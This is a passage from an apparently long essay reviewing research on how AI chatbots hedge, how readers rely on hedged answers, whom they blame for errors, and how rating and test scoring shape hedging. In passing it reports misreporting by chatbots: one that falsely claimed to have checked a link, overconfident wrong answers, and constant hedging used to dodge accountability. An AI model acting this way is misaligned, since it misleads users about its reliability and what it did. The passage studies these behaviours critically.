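which is above zero only if p is more than 0.7. The organiser should therefore run the trip only if the chance of a dry day is above 70 percent.

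A chatbot with a forecast of an 80 percent chance of dry weather tells a trip organiser that tomorrow will "likely" be dry. The organiser takes "likely" to mean 65 percent, which would give the trip an expected loss of £50, and cancels. At 80 percent, the trip had an expected profit of £100. The misunderstanding changes the decision only when the chance the organiser needs lies between 65 and 80 percent. An organiser who needed a 50 percent chance would have gone ahead either way, and one who needed 90 percent would have been right to cancel.

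If "likely" means more likely than not, the chatbot's claim is true at 80 percent and would also be true at 65. It also satisfies van Elswyk's positional norm, because a dry day is probable on the chatbot's evidence. The organiser's mistake was to read a specific number into "likely", and other people would read in a different one. In the University of Illinois survey, at least half of the respondents put "likely" at 70 or below, so they would cancel, while at least a quarter put it at 75 or above and would go.

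"Very good chance" would be a better choice of words. People's median estimate for it is 80 percent, and the middle half of the answers all lie above 70, so most organisers who read that phrase would run the trip. The error could be more dangerous with "unlikely". Petridis and colleagues point out that a patient told side effects are "unlikely" may think the risk is lower than the model's own figure.

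Adding the number is simpler. If the chatbot says "likely (about 80 percent)", the organiser doesn't have to translate the word and runs the trip. The number needs to be in the sentence, because people don't reliably use a separate key. The University of Illinois page describes a study of 23 NATO officers who knew the scale Sherman Kent had proposed for the CIA but didn't follow it when they interpreted sentences about Soviet plans. Psychologists later tested sentences from UN climate reports, and readers agreed more on what the words meant when the numbers were beside the words than when readers could look up the numbers in a table.

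Giving the number can also make things worse, because the organiser will act on it even if it is wrong. Suppose that when the chatbot gives an 80 percent chance of a dry day, only 65 percent of those days turn out dry. An organiser who takes "likely" to mean 65 percent cancels and breaks even, while one who trusts the stated 80 percent runs the trips and loses an average of £50 on each.

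## Whether users treat hedged AI answers as weaker

A hedge can weaken an AI answer in two ways. The reader may be less inclined to believe the answer or act on it, and may also hold its source less responsible if it is wrong. These effects can occur separately. For example, someone writing a leaflet might read "I think the Forth Bridge opened in 1889" and print the date just as they would have without the hedge, but complain less when they learn that it is wrong. Researchers have run several experiments on whether people believe hedged answers, but have paid much less attention to whom users blame for a mistake.

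### Relying on the answer or looking it up

People respond strongly to some hedges and much less to others. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, recorded how often people relied on an answer, depending on the phrase that introduced it:

| How the answer began | Relied on it |
| --- | --- |
| I'm not completely sure, maybe it's | 0% |
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
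| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| It's most likely | 84% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

People relied on the hedge "It's most likely" nearly as often as on "I am certain". The difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may well be due to chance, because the published percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase.

Relying less on hedged answers helps people only if their own answers improve. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this with 404 people, who answered medical questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in the engine and agreed with it less often, and their own answers became more accurate. The improvement seems to have come from accepting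 fewer of the engine's wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects in the same direction that weren't statistically significant.

First-person hedges had the clearest effect, although they are the hardest to justify for a system that may not think anything. This is awkward for anyone who wants chatbots to avoid "I". But the experiment doesn't firmly establish that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones, because one effect can be significant and the other not even when the difference between them isn't significant. The wordings also differ in more than the pronoun. A patient could take "It's not clear" to mean that doctors disagree, which is no reason to doubt the search engine in particular.

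### What the model knows and what the reader thinks it knows

Readers usually have only an answer's wording to judge it by, even when the model has information about how likely the answer is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of that information reaches the reader. They took a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, or to its own answer being true. People then read only the model's explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. In the paper's illustration, a model assigns its chosen answer a probability of 0.46, but a person who reads the explanation is 95 percent sure the answer is correct.

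Steyvers and colleagues look at two gaps between models and readers. One is in calibration, and the other is in discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. A reader who was 95 percent sure of every answer couldn't discriminate at all, and would also be badly calibrated unless nearly all the answers were correct.

In the first experiment, 122 people read ordinary explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o-mini, all now old, and tended to overestimate how often the models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. In the second, 179 people read explanations of three lengths that opened with low, medium or high confidence. Both gaps narrowed when the opening matched the model's own confidence.

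The size of the original gaps depends partly on the questions. Steyvers and colleagues chose them to cover the range of model confidence fairly evenly, and the three models got only 50 to 63 percent right. A participant used to chatbots doing better on everyday questions would look overconfident in this experiment. Most participants also lacked the expertise to judge the multiple-choice answers, so the wording probably influenced them more than it would an expert. But neither point explains why matching the wording to the model's confidence helped. The models' confidence gave some indication of when they were wrong, and their usual explanations didn't convey it.

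### Hedging in Japanese

How much doubt a hedge conveys also depends on how often people use it. Linguists have found that Japanese speakers routinely use phrases like "I think" and "maybe", while German and Mandarin speakers use more expressions of certainty. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) investigated whether models follow these habits and whether readers allow for them.

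One study gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models the same 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, along with examples of how to express confidence in each answer. In Japanese, 59 percent of GPT-4o's expressions were weak, such as "I think", compared with about 4 percent in English. Strong expressions made up 42 percent in English, 53 percent in German and 80 percent in Mandarin.

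To study readers, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 people for each of three language pairs, which matched English with French, German or Japanese. Each person saw 30 items in English and 30 in the other language. An item was a hard geography question, such as the capital of Kiribati, followed by the start of a reply that stopped before the answer, such as "I think it's...". The person then chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. The researchers left out Mandarin because the models had produced too few weak expressions in it.

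French and German hedges had about the same effect as English ones. Bilingual readers relied more on hedged replies in Japanese than they did in English. Japanese users therefore see more hedges but give each one less weight, as expected if hedging is partly politeness.

However, these readers also relied on strongly worded replies more often in Japanese (79 percent of the time) than in English (66 percent on average). Politeness can explain why readers would discount a routine "I think", but not why they would find "I'm certain" more persuasive. Perhaps readers of Japanese give less weight to any comment on confidence.

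Rathi and colleagues conclude that Japanese users face a greater risk from overconfident answers. They multiply how often people rely on a strongly worded reply by how often such replies are wrong. For GPT-4o this gives 0.66 × 0.11, or about 7.5 percent, in English and 0.79 × 0.15, or about 11.7 percent, in Japanese. But these percentages cover only strongly worded replies, which may be less common in Japanese. If they made up a quarter of GPT-4o's Japanese replies, 2.9 percent of all its Japanese replies would be strongly worded, wrong and believed, compared with 3.1 percent in English. A full comparison would also have to count the hedged errors that people believed. The calculation also combines error rates on exam questions with reliance rates measured on geography questions, so it is only a rough guide to either.

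### Well-placed and misplaced hedges

If people rely less on hedged answers, it matters which answers are hedged. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the effect of placement by adding the same hedges to different parts of the same conversations.

The conversations came from a puzzle in which a person tells an AI system, here GPT-4.1, which pieces to place. Only the person can see the target pattern, and only the system can see the 24 available pieces, many of which look alike. If the person asks for the pink spiral piece and there are two, the system may pick the wrong one and report only that it has placed the pink spiral piece.

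The researchers showed recordings of these conversations to 210 people in the UK and asked them to take the instructing person's side. For each selected turn, they judged how likely it was that the system had chosen the right piece and how confident it sounded. They also said whether they would accept the move, undo it, ask the system to explain or verify it, or give a more specific instruction. These were stated intentions, and nothing they chose changed the conversation. Each person saw one of five versions:

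| What people saw | Accepted right pieces | Accepted wrong pieces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges on wrong pieces only | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges where the system was unsure | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, people accepted wrong pieces as readily as right ones. Adding a precise description significantly reduced acceptance of wrong pieces, although the system sounded just as confident. Someone who asked for a pink spiral can see the mistake when the system reports placing a blue one. An unhedged but specific statement can therefore make readers less likely to accept a wrong answer, as a hedge can, if they have something to compare it with.

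In the third version, the researchers used the right answers to place hedges on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. Acceptance of the hedged moves fell from 59 percent with the description alone to 34 percent, a significant drop (p = 0.014 after correction for multiple tests). Acceptance of the right moves, which were never hedged, fell from 79 to 74 percent, which wasn't significant. People in this group decided about as well as people who could see the board.

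On the hedged moves, readers' ratings of how confident the system sounded dropped by 50 points out of 100, but their estimates of the chance that it had the right piece dropped by only 17. Readers evidently noticed that the system sounded unsure and still thought it had a fair chance of being right.

A working system can't place hedges this way, because it doesn't know which of its answers are wrong. For the fourth version, Poelitz and colleagues therefore used GPT-4.1's own stated probabilities for each piece. They measured how widely these were spread by their entropy,

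H = −Σ p ln p

which is zero when the system puts all its probability on one piece and grows as it spreads the probability over more. They added a hedge whenever H was above 1.34, slightly less than the value for an even choice between four pieces (ln 4, or 1.39).

This rule put hedges on 42 moves, of which 29 were wrong, so 69 percent of the hedges were in the right place. The effects on acceptance, compared with the description alone, were as follows:

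| Type of move | Without hedges | With the system's hedges | Statistical result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong, hedged | 57% | 41% | Not significant (p = 0.22) |
| Right, hedged | 87% | 49% | Not tested separately |
| Wrong, not hedged | 56% | 62% | Not tested separately |
| Right, not hedged | 69% | 72% | Not tested separately |

Acceptance fell most, from 87 to 49 percent, on right moves that the system hedged by mistake. There were only 13 such moves, and Poelitz and colleagues present the drop as a description rather than a tested result. Across all the right moves, hedged or not, acceptance fell by 18 points, which wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.09).

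GPT-4.1 chose the wrong piece on about 64 percent of the moves in the study, so hedges placed at random would have landed on wrong moves nearly as often as the 69 percent observed. On these moves, the system's stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right pieces from wrong ones, although it did somewhat better on the full set of recordings. The fourth version is therefore close to a test of random hedging, and a system that detected its own errors moderately well might do better.

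Poelitz and colleagues conclude that hedges based on the system's own uncertainty can do more harm than good. People who saw them were significantly worse at telling right moves from wrong ones than people who saw the well-placed hedges. They also did worse than people who saw no hedges, but not significantly, so this experiment doesn't establish the harm, although it is plausible.

The cost of misplaced hedges also depends on how often the system is right. Suppose a good decision means accepting a right piece or declining to accept a wrong one. The acceptance rates in the study then give these shares of good decisions:

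| What people saw | System right 36% of the time | System right 80% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description only | 56% | 71% |
| Hedges on wrong pieces only | 67% | 72% |
| Hedges where the system was unsure | 54% | 58% |

At the study's low accuracy, the system's own hedges lowered the score by only about two points. If the system were right 80 percent of the time and people behaved the same way, those hedges would lower it by 13 points, because most of the answers people doubted would be right. Well-placed hedges would barely raise the score. They could still be worth having if accepting a wrong answer is far worse than checking a right one, as it might be with medical advice. People would probably adjust their behaviour as they learned how accurate the system was.

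Even a well-placed hedge is useful only if the reader can act on it. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues in which people followed a system's low-confidence recommendations less often but made no better decisions, because they found the same cases difficult. Citations can help by giving readers a way to check the answer. In a preliminary experiment with chatbot answers that cited sources, people checked the citations more often when the answer expressed uncertainty. Expressed uncertainty also made them less likely to adopt answers whose citations didn't match, but had little effect when the citations matched.

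Models rarely gave people that chance in the puzzle task. Without added hedges, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 each hedged less than 1 percent of the time. When given images of the pieces, they asked for clarification on 3.5 to 16.7 percent of instructions, with GPT-5 asking most often.

### Warnings about the whole system

Disclaimers that don't single out any claim, such as "AI can make mistakes", seem to have little effect on how much people trust the answers. In October 2023, 508 adults in Germany read a chatbot's answers about nanoparticles in sunscreen, and some first saw a warning that the chatbot's data came from unknown sources and might be of poor quality. The warning had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers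 had decided in advance to treat as meaningful.

Many participants may not have noticed the warning, since more than half failed a check on whether they remembered what they had been told about the chatbot's sources. But excluding those participants didn't change the result, so inattention is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The answers about sunscreen were also accurate, so people who kept trusting them weren't making a mistake.

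In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, a misleading AI-generated article influenced people's reasoning whether the researchers attributed it to a person or to AI. A simple disclaimer that AI-generated information may be misleading didn't change this. A stronger warning, designed to discredit AI as a source before people read the article, lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence. Refuting the false content afterwards worked better.

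Hedges on single claims look better than disclaimers, but no experiment here compared the two directly. People in the puzzle study said what they would do next, while people in the sunscreen study rated their trust. Some of the apparent advantage of hedges could come from that difference, or from a hedge being harder to overlook when it is part of the answer.

### Who answers for a mistake

People can believe a claim without holding its source responsible for it. *How humans process language (they think) is machine generated*, a preprint, reports that people believed sentences labelled as AI-generated even when they considered the source unreliable. They also accepted what the sentences took for granted, as "The council regrets closing the bridge" takes for granted that the council closed it. People treated an unreliable human speaker much the same way. If they apply the same habits to both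 kinds of speaker, they may well treat hedges from both alike too, but the experiments measured what people accepted and not whom they held responsible.

Real conversations offer some evidence about blame. In *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, a master's thesis from Nijmegen, Erdal (2025) searched nearly a million conversations with ChatGPT for users who kept returning to an obvious error. He found 24 and analysed six of them closely. They date from 2023 and 2024 and involve GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

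Some users demanded explanations. One asked about the asteroid Perdix, corrected the number the chatbot gave, and asked why it had been wrong and whether it had hallucinated. When the chatbot denied hallucinating, the user didn't accept its explanation and wrote, "i think you may have hallucinated". Another user, who wanted a summary of a Canadian court case, never asked for an explanation. After several errors, this user pasted in the correct information and later told the chatbot to leave out a false detail.

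A third user accused the chatbot of inventing websites, then rebuked it when it said it had. The user's first prompt had told the chatbot to make up answers when it didn't know them, so the user was blaming it for following instructions.

The thesis takes its title from the complaint of a user who had received three dead links to a laptop maker's website. The chatbot replied that the link might have changed since it last checked, but Erdal points out that it had never checked any link. The reply hedged its guess about the website but not its false claim to have checked the link. Chatbots can appear to take responsibility for a claim by apologising, explaining and withdrawing it, but the explanation may be no more reliable than the original error.

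The same user had reported the first dead link with the words "I think that link is wrong", although the page said that it couldn't be found. Erdal reads this hedge as tact rather than doubt. So at least one user was as polite to a chatbot as people are to one another, and might also have been forgiving if the chatbot had hedged. Erdal doesn't compare hedged errors with unhedged ones, so we can't tell from these conversations. He also searched for complaints and repeated apologies, so we can't tell from the thesis how many users notice an error and leave without complaining.

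Responsibility shifts again when a user passes an answer on. Erdal mentions a report on closing eight schools in Tromsø, Norway, that cited nonexistent sources. Its authors admitted having relied on ChatGPT, and the scandal led to formal investigations. Pointing to ChatGPT evidently didn't protect them the way van Elswyk's right of deferral protects someone who repeats a flat assertion. If a chatbot's flat answer gives its user so little protection, a hedge can't reduce that protection by much, though it may still have warned the user to check.

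### An experiment on hedges and blame

None of these studies varies both the hedge and the speaker and then reveals an error. An experiment could do this by showing participants an answer to someone who needs the opening date of a bridge. The answer would be either flat or hedged, and attributed to either a librarian or a chatbot. Participants would estimate the chance that the date was right and decide whether to print it. The researchers would then reveal that it was wrong and ask participants how much blame the source deserved, whether it should withdraw the claim, and whether they would rely on it again.

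The important result would be whether the hedge reduces blame by the same amount for both speakers. Suppose the average ratings of blame, out of 100, were as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Source | Flat answer | Hedged answer | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Librarian | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Chatbot | 45 | 35 | 10 |

The hedge would reduce the librarian's blame by 20 points more than the chatbot's. That might mean people don't think of a chatbot as committed to its claims even without a hedge. But the chatbot also starts with less blame, which leaves less room for a reduction. Some of the blame it didn't receive may have gone to the company behind it and the person who printed the date, so the researchers should ask about each of them separately.

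The starting levels of trust would differ too. In a second German experiment on sunscreen, 1,059 people read the same information from either a chatbot or a scientist. They rated the scientist more trustworthy, by 5.64 to 5.11 on a seven-point scale. A new experiment would need to measure belief before revealing the error, since people may blame a source less simply because they never believed it. Some participants should also learn that the date was correct, to show whether people dislike hedging even when the answer is right.

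If the hedge made people both believe the chatbot less and blame it less, they would be treating the chatbot much like a human speaker. If they believed it less but blamed it just as much, they would be treating the hedge more like the grade on a box of eggs, which helps a buyer know what to expect but doesn't excuse anyone. Either result would show what people assume about chatbots, not whether a chatbot really makes commitments.

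Such an experiment would need about 800 people, 200 in each of the four groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points between the two reductions. This assumes that individual ratings of blame have a standard deviation of 25 points, so that with n people per group the difference between the reductions has a standard error of 50/√n.

One revealed error is a reasonable test of an answer stated flatly, but a poor test of one marked "likely", because some claims marked "likely" should turn out to be false. Another version could show participants ten answers marked "likely" and reveal that either three or eight were wrong. If participants blamed the chatbot about equally in both cases, they would be treating the hedge as a general excuse. If they blamed it much more for eight errors, they would be holding it to roughly what "likely" means.

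## Whether constant hedging lets a model avoid commitment

If people blame a source less for its hedged mistakes, a source that hedges everything might escape blame altogether. Suppose a chatbot puts "I think" before every date it gives. If a user finds a wrong date, the chatbot can reply that it only said it thought so. Such a chatbot can be criticised for never committing to an answer and for depriving users of firm answers it could have given. If it can't foresee its own mistakes, though, it arguably shouldn't state anything without a hedge. The criticism is much stronger if the chatbot can tell its better answers from its worse ones.

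### What the hearer loses

Van Elswyk calls hedging strategic when it suits the speaker but the hearer would be better off with a firmer claim or a different hedge. The positional norm allows such hedging, even though the speaker could have made a stronger claim.

Strategic hedging requires a speaker with something to gain. If language models have no interests, and so no commitments to avoid, any strategy must belong to the developer, who may not want to be held responsible for a wrong date or dose. Otherwise the hedging is habitual, and the model hedges claims regardless of how well supported they are. In both cases, the user gets a less firm answer than the model could have given.

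Some hedges make a constant hedger harder to catch than others. Someone who says "might" about every date can get every date wrong without breaching the positional norm, as long as their evidence never ruled those dates out. "I think" is almost as safe, because nobody else can check what the speaker thinks. "Probably" is riskier, because a long enough record of false claims would show that the word was wrong.

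Constant hedging also weakens the practice it relies on. Van Elswyk argues that hedging, like a heart, is useful only if it works reliably. If hedges stop indicating which claims are risky, hearers will either ignore hedged claims or believe them as if they were unhedged, and speakers will gain nothing by hedging. Hedges are easy to fake because anyone can say "I think". Speakers use them honestly only because people value honesty, criticise those who mislead them and remember who did.

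None of this counts against hedging often. According to a 1982 study by Prince and colleagues, cited by Van Elswyk, people in some settings hedge about every fifteen seconds. At an ordinary speaking pace, that is one hedge in roughly forty words, so a speaker can still make many unhedged claims.

### Two assistants that are right equally often

Suppose two assistants each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. One hedges 20 of its answers, 12 of which are wrong. The other hedges all 100 in the same words.

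| Answers | Number | Right | Wrong | Share right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selective assistant, flat | 80 | 72 | 8 | 90% |
| Selective assistant, hedged | 20 | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| Constant hedger, hedged | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80% |

A user with time to check 20 answers can check the ones the selective assistant hedged and find 12 mistakes. With the constant hedger, the user has to pick 20 answers at random and will find about four mistakes. Finding 12 would take about 60 checks. A hedge on every answer works like a disclaimer, and is no more useful for choosing which answers to check than no hedges at all.

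The value of well-placed hedges depends on the stakes. Suppose that the user gains one point by relying on a right answer, loses L points by relying on a wrong one, and gains nothing by looking the answer up. If an answer has a chance p of being right, relying on it gains

p − L(1 − p)

on average. That is above zero only if p is more than L/(1 + L). The table shows the best total a user could expect from 100 answers, treating flat and hedged answers differently where that helps:

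| Points lost on a wrong answer | Chance needed to rely on an answer | Selective assistant | Constant hedger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 33% | 70 | 70 |
| 1 | 50% | 64 | 60 |
| 4 | 80% | 40 | 0 |
| 10 | 91% | 0 | 0 |

If mistakes do little harm, the user should rely on every answer, and if they do great harm, the user should look everything up. The hedges don't affect the decision in either case. They help when the user needs an answer to have at least some chance of being right, between 40 and 90 percent, before relying on it. When a mistake loses the user four points, a user of the constant hedger can at best break even, although 80 of its answers are right.

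An ordinary model could hedge about as well as the selective assistant if its wording followed a typical confidence signal. If we pick one of the assistant's right answers and one of its wrong answers at random, the right one is flat and the wrong one hedged 54 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.6), and both have the same wording 42 percent of the time. Counting those ties as half, the probability that the right answer sounds surer is 0.54 + 0.21, or 0.75. That is within the range that Yona and colleagues found for most confidence signals on realistic factual questions.

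### When every answer deserves a hedge

Now suppose that the constant hedger has no way to tell which of its 100 answers are right. It produced the 80 right ones and the 20 wrong ones in the same way, so it arguably doesn't know any of the things it says, including the true ones. If a flat assertion signals knowledge, the assistant must hedge every answer or withhold it. Hedging is the honest choice, since withholding would deprive the user of 80 right answers. If the assistant says "probably" each time, and its users take the word to mean about 80 percent, its hedges are also factually calibrated.

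The positional norm doesn't help much in judging constant hedgers, because it permits an assistant to hedge every answer even if it could have hedged selectively. If the assistant could have been selective, the complaint is that it misled people by implicature, or simply that it was less useful than it could have been.

On some tasks, a model can't tell which of its answers are right. In the puzzle that Poelitz and colleagues used, GPT-4.1's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right moves from wrong ones. Hedging only some moves would have encouraged people to trust the others without good reason. GPT-4.1 could instead have hedged every move, or warned at the start that it often picked the wrong piece, though people may take little notice of a general warning.

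The harm to the user comes from hedging every answer in the same way, and a system that must always hedge can still vary how strongly it does so. The selective assistant could say "I think it opened in 1890" for answers it now states without a hedge, and "I'm only guessing, but it may have been 1890" for those it now hedges. The user would still learn which 20 answers to check, even though the assistant never made a flat assertion.

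People can also recover from a few needless hedges. In experiments in *Relying on the Unreliable*, participants played 50 rounds of a quiz on capital cities with a fictional assistant called Marvin. They decided whether to rely on each answer and then received feedback. When Marvin sounded sure of its right answers and unsure of its wrong ones, participants scored 97 percent.

For two other groups, the researchers gave five of Marvin's first 20 answers wording that didn't match whether they were right. In one group, needless hedges on right answers cut the score to 66 percent, but it rose to 98 percent once the wording matched the answers again. In the other, confident wording on wrong answers cut the score only to 76 percent, but it recovered only to 86 percent. Needless hedging therefore did more damage at first but less in the long run. However, each group had only 25 people, and the researchers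 removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to filter out people who weren't trying. The recovery also depended on later rounds in which Marvin hedged well, and a model that always hedges would have no such rounds.

### Whether hedging protects human speakers

People who call hedging evasive assume that it protects the speaker. In 2015, McCready proposed a theory of how it might. In this theory, hearers remember whether a speaker's claims turned out to be true, and the speaker's reputation is the share that did. Speakers who share only certainties often have nothing useful to say, but those who also share hunches will make more mistakes and may lose people's trust. According to van Elswyk's summary of the theory, hedging avoids this problem because a hedged claim doesn't affect the speaker's reputation, whether it is true or false.

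Constant hedging would then protect speakers completely, but they would never earn a reputation. The selective assistant's flat claims would give it a record of 72 right answers out of 80. The constant hedger would give its users no record to base their trust on, however often it was right.

In *We might be wrong, but we think that hedging doesn't protect your reputation*, Collins and Hahn report six experiments that found no clear evidence that hedging protects a speaker's reputation. In four of them, people rated a speaker's reliability from 0 to 10 before and after the speaker said something unlikely. For example, a clinical nurse specialist recommended valium for a severe cough. Some participants read the claim without a hedge, and others read it with "I suspect that" or "I might be wrong, but I think". Ratings fell by similar amounts either way. Taken together, the results were at least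 six times as likely if hedging made no difference as under the alternative Collins and Hahn considered.

Participants had noticed the hedges. In the two experiments that measured this, they rated the hedged claims as weaker, at about 5 out of 10 compared with about 8 for unhedged claims.

The last two experiments used 20 speakers and a reliability scale from 0 to 100. Separate groups of participants read no claim, a flat claim or one of two kinds of hedged claim. In the sixth experiment, they also learned that the claim was wrong. The average ratings were as follows:

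| What the speaker said | Truth not revealed | Claim revealed as wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No claim | 74 | 77 |
| Flat claim | 51 | 25 |
| "I suspect that..." | 49 | 22 |
| "I might be wrong, but I think..." | 49 | 30 |

"I suspect" didn't help the speaker in either experiment. The longer hedge may have reduced the speaker's loss by about five points when the claim was wrong, but the estimates were too imprecise to establish this. Even if the reduction is real, it is small compared with the 52 points the speaker lost for making a false claim without a hedge.

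All the claims were implausible, which may have made it unusually hard for a hedge to help. A nurse who even suspects that valium is one of the best treatments for a cough has shown poor judgement. Collins and Hahn accept that a hedge might work better for a plausible claim that turns out false, such as a journalist's tip on a horse with an excellent record, although they doubt such a mistake would damage a reputation much even without a hedge. Chatbots often make plausible mistakes, such as giving a date that is off by a year, so the results may not apply to them.

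Participants in the experiments who read hedged claims also read no flat ones, so they had nothing to compare the hedges with. Collins and Hahn suggest that hedging may need an explicit contrast. If Bob says it will rain, Sandy asks whether he is sure, and he replies "Well, I suspect it will", his hedge is easy to notice. If hedges protect speakers only by contrast with firmer claims, constant hedging would protect them least.

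Mahr and Csibra (2021), in *The effect of source claims on statement believability and speaker accountability*, did compare flat statements with ones attributed to someone else. In their first experiment, 427 people read pairs of conflicting statements, such as two brothers' reports of a basketball score. In some pairs, one speaker made the claim flatly and the other began with "Somebody told me that". Participants rated how much they believed each speaker on a scale from 1 to 6. They then learned that both speakers were wrong and rated how much they blamed each for misleading them.

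Compared with a flat statement, "Somebody told me" lowered blame by 1.54 points, but it also lowered belief by 1.73. Belief and blame also tended to go together when both brothers spoke flatly, while how likely participants had rated a statement beforehand didn't predict blame. Mahr and Csibra suspect that people believe a statement more when the speaker seems more committed to it, but they note that people could instead be blaming speakers more for claims they were led to believe. On either explanation, a speaker who hedges everything to avoid blame should expect people to believe less of what they say.

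The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. "Somebody told me" points to another person who can take the blame, whereas "I suspect" doesn't. Mahr and Csibra also asked how much people blamed a speaker for misleading them, while Collins and Hahn asked how reliable the speaker was. A hedge can excuse a mistake without making the speaker seem any better informed. For example, a user might forgive a chatbot for a hedged error about a bridge but stop asking it about bridges.

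Research on witnesses suggests that selective hedging can help speakers. Van Elswyk cites the 2007 study by Tenney and colleagues and several later ones as evidence that people more readily believe speakers who seem calibrated, meaning those who hesitate when they are wrong and sound confident when they are right. A constant hedger would not seem calibrated, because it hesitates even when it is right.

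The choice of hedge can also affect who gets credit for a correct prediction. Collins and Hahn describe a 1988 experiment by Teigen in which one expert said it was "possible" that oil would reach $20, and another said it was "not quite certain" that it would. After learning that oil had reached $20, participants judged the first expert to have been more right, even though they thought this expert had a lower probability in mind. This suggests that hedged claims can earn credit, so a speaker who always says "possibly" may be able to take credit for correct predictions without accepting blame for wrong ones.

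### How often models hedge

On factual questions, models have mostly hedged too little. *Relying on the Unreliable* tested nine models in 2023, all now old, and found confidence markers of any kind in no more than about 5 percent of their answers to ordinary prompts. When asked to express how sure they were, the models used strengthening phrases in 24 percent of answers and weakening ones in 15 to 20 percent, depending on the type of prompt. Answers with strengthening phrases were right only 53 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for answers with weakening ones, so the hedges were somewhat informative.

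In March 2025, the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave chatbots excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify details such as the headline, date and publisher. Ulmer and colleagues report that ChatGPT was wrong 67 percent of the time, hedged only 7.5 percent of its responses and never declined to answer. Even if every hedge was on a wrong answer, almost nine in ten wrong answers had no hedge. More recent models can be just as reluctant to hedge, as GPT-5.5 was in Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle.

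The questions in these tests all had right answers. A chatbot may behave differently if someone asks whether a tax is fair. It could state what supporters and opponents believe without hedging and never take a side, and a count of hedges could miss that it avoided the question. That may be reasonable in a moral dispute, since the chatbot isn't holding back a fact it knows, but it would be a poor way to answer a question about when a bridge opened.

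Models also hedge more in some situations than in others, even when the questions are the same. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, 250 trivia questions and varied the role the model played, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. With no role, most models either did not mention their confidence or expressed it only in words or only in numbers. In roles with a strict hierarchy, such as a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers.

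Models hedged more when told they were speaking to a monarch, though this doesn't make them less likely to know the answer to a trivia question. People also hedge more with those above them, so the models were imitating human manners, as we would expect if hedges are phrases picked up in training. But users who don't know what the model was told can't tell whether a hedge reflects deference or doubt. Depending on the model and the setting, strengthening phrases also appeared almost entirely with right answers and weakening phrases with wrong ones, or the pattern was reversed.

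Role-play is an extreme test, and these models are no longer current. However, developers routinely give chatbots a role in their standing instructions. A company that tells its chatbot to be a humble assistant to valued customers could easily make it hedge habitually without intending to avoid responsibility.

### What raters and tests reward

People may criticize or stop trusting someone who hedges everything. The closest equivalent for a model is training on people's ratings, which seem to have discouraged hedging whether or not the hedges were well placed.

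*Relying on the Unreliable* examined datasets, including some from OpenAI and Anthropic, in which raters compared pairs of answers. Weakening phrases appeared in 5.02 percent of the answers that raters rejected and 4.47 percent of those they chose. Raters chose answers with weakening phrases 9 percent less often than plain answers. The hedged answers may also have been less accurate, so these results don't prove that raters disliked the hedges themselves.

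A reward model trained on such comparisons gives clearer evidence, because the researchers could vary the phrase while asking the same kind of question about a capital city. It gave plain replies an average score of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for replies with a strengthening phrase such as "I'm certain" and −1.86 for replies with a weakening one. A model trained to raise these scores would learn to avoid mentioning its confidence, and especially to avoid admitting doubt. Consistent with this, in the model families tested, versions without this training used more weakening phrases than strengthening ones, while versions with it used more strengthening phrases.

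This evidence comes from 2023, and developers may have changed their ratings since. It also explains only why models hedge too little. If a chatbot hedges everything, the cause is more likely to be its instructions, or training that rewarded caution for its own sake.

Tests can create a similar pressure. Accuracy, the usual score for factual questions, gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10 percent chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining, so it should always guess. A test can change this by taking away k points for a wrong answer. Guessing then pays only if the chance of being right is above k/(1 + k). To make a model answer only when its chance is above some threshold t, the penalty should be

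k = t/(1 − t)

which is 1 point for a threshold of 50 percent, 3 points for 75 percent and 9 points for 90 percent.

A penalty of this kind discourages guessing, but it doesn't by itself reward a well-placed hedge. If the marker ignores the wording, "I think it was 1890" and "It was 1890" get the same score, so the selective assistant scores the same as the constant hedger. If the marker treats a hedged answer as declining to answer, the constant hedger scores zero, which at least makes hedging everything a bad strategy. But a correct hedged answer also scores zero, even though it could have given the user a useful lead.

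A better test would score how sure each answer leaves the reader. One standard rule gives an answer

1 − (c − x)²

where c is the reader's confidence in it, from 0 to 1, and x is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Four assistants that each get 80 answers out of 100 right would then average these scores:

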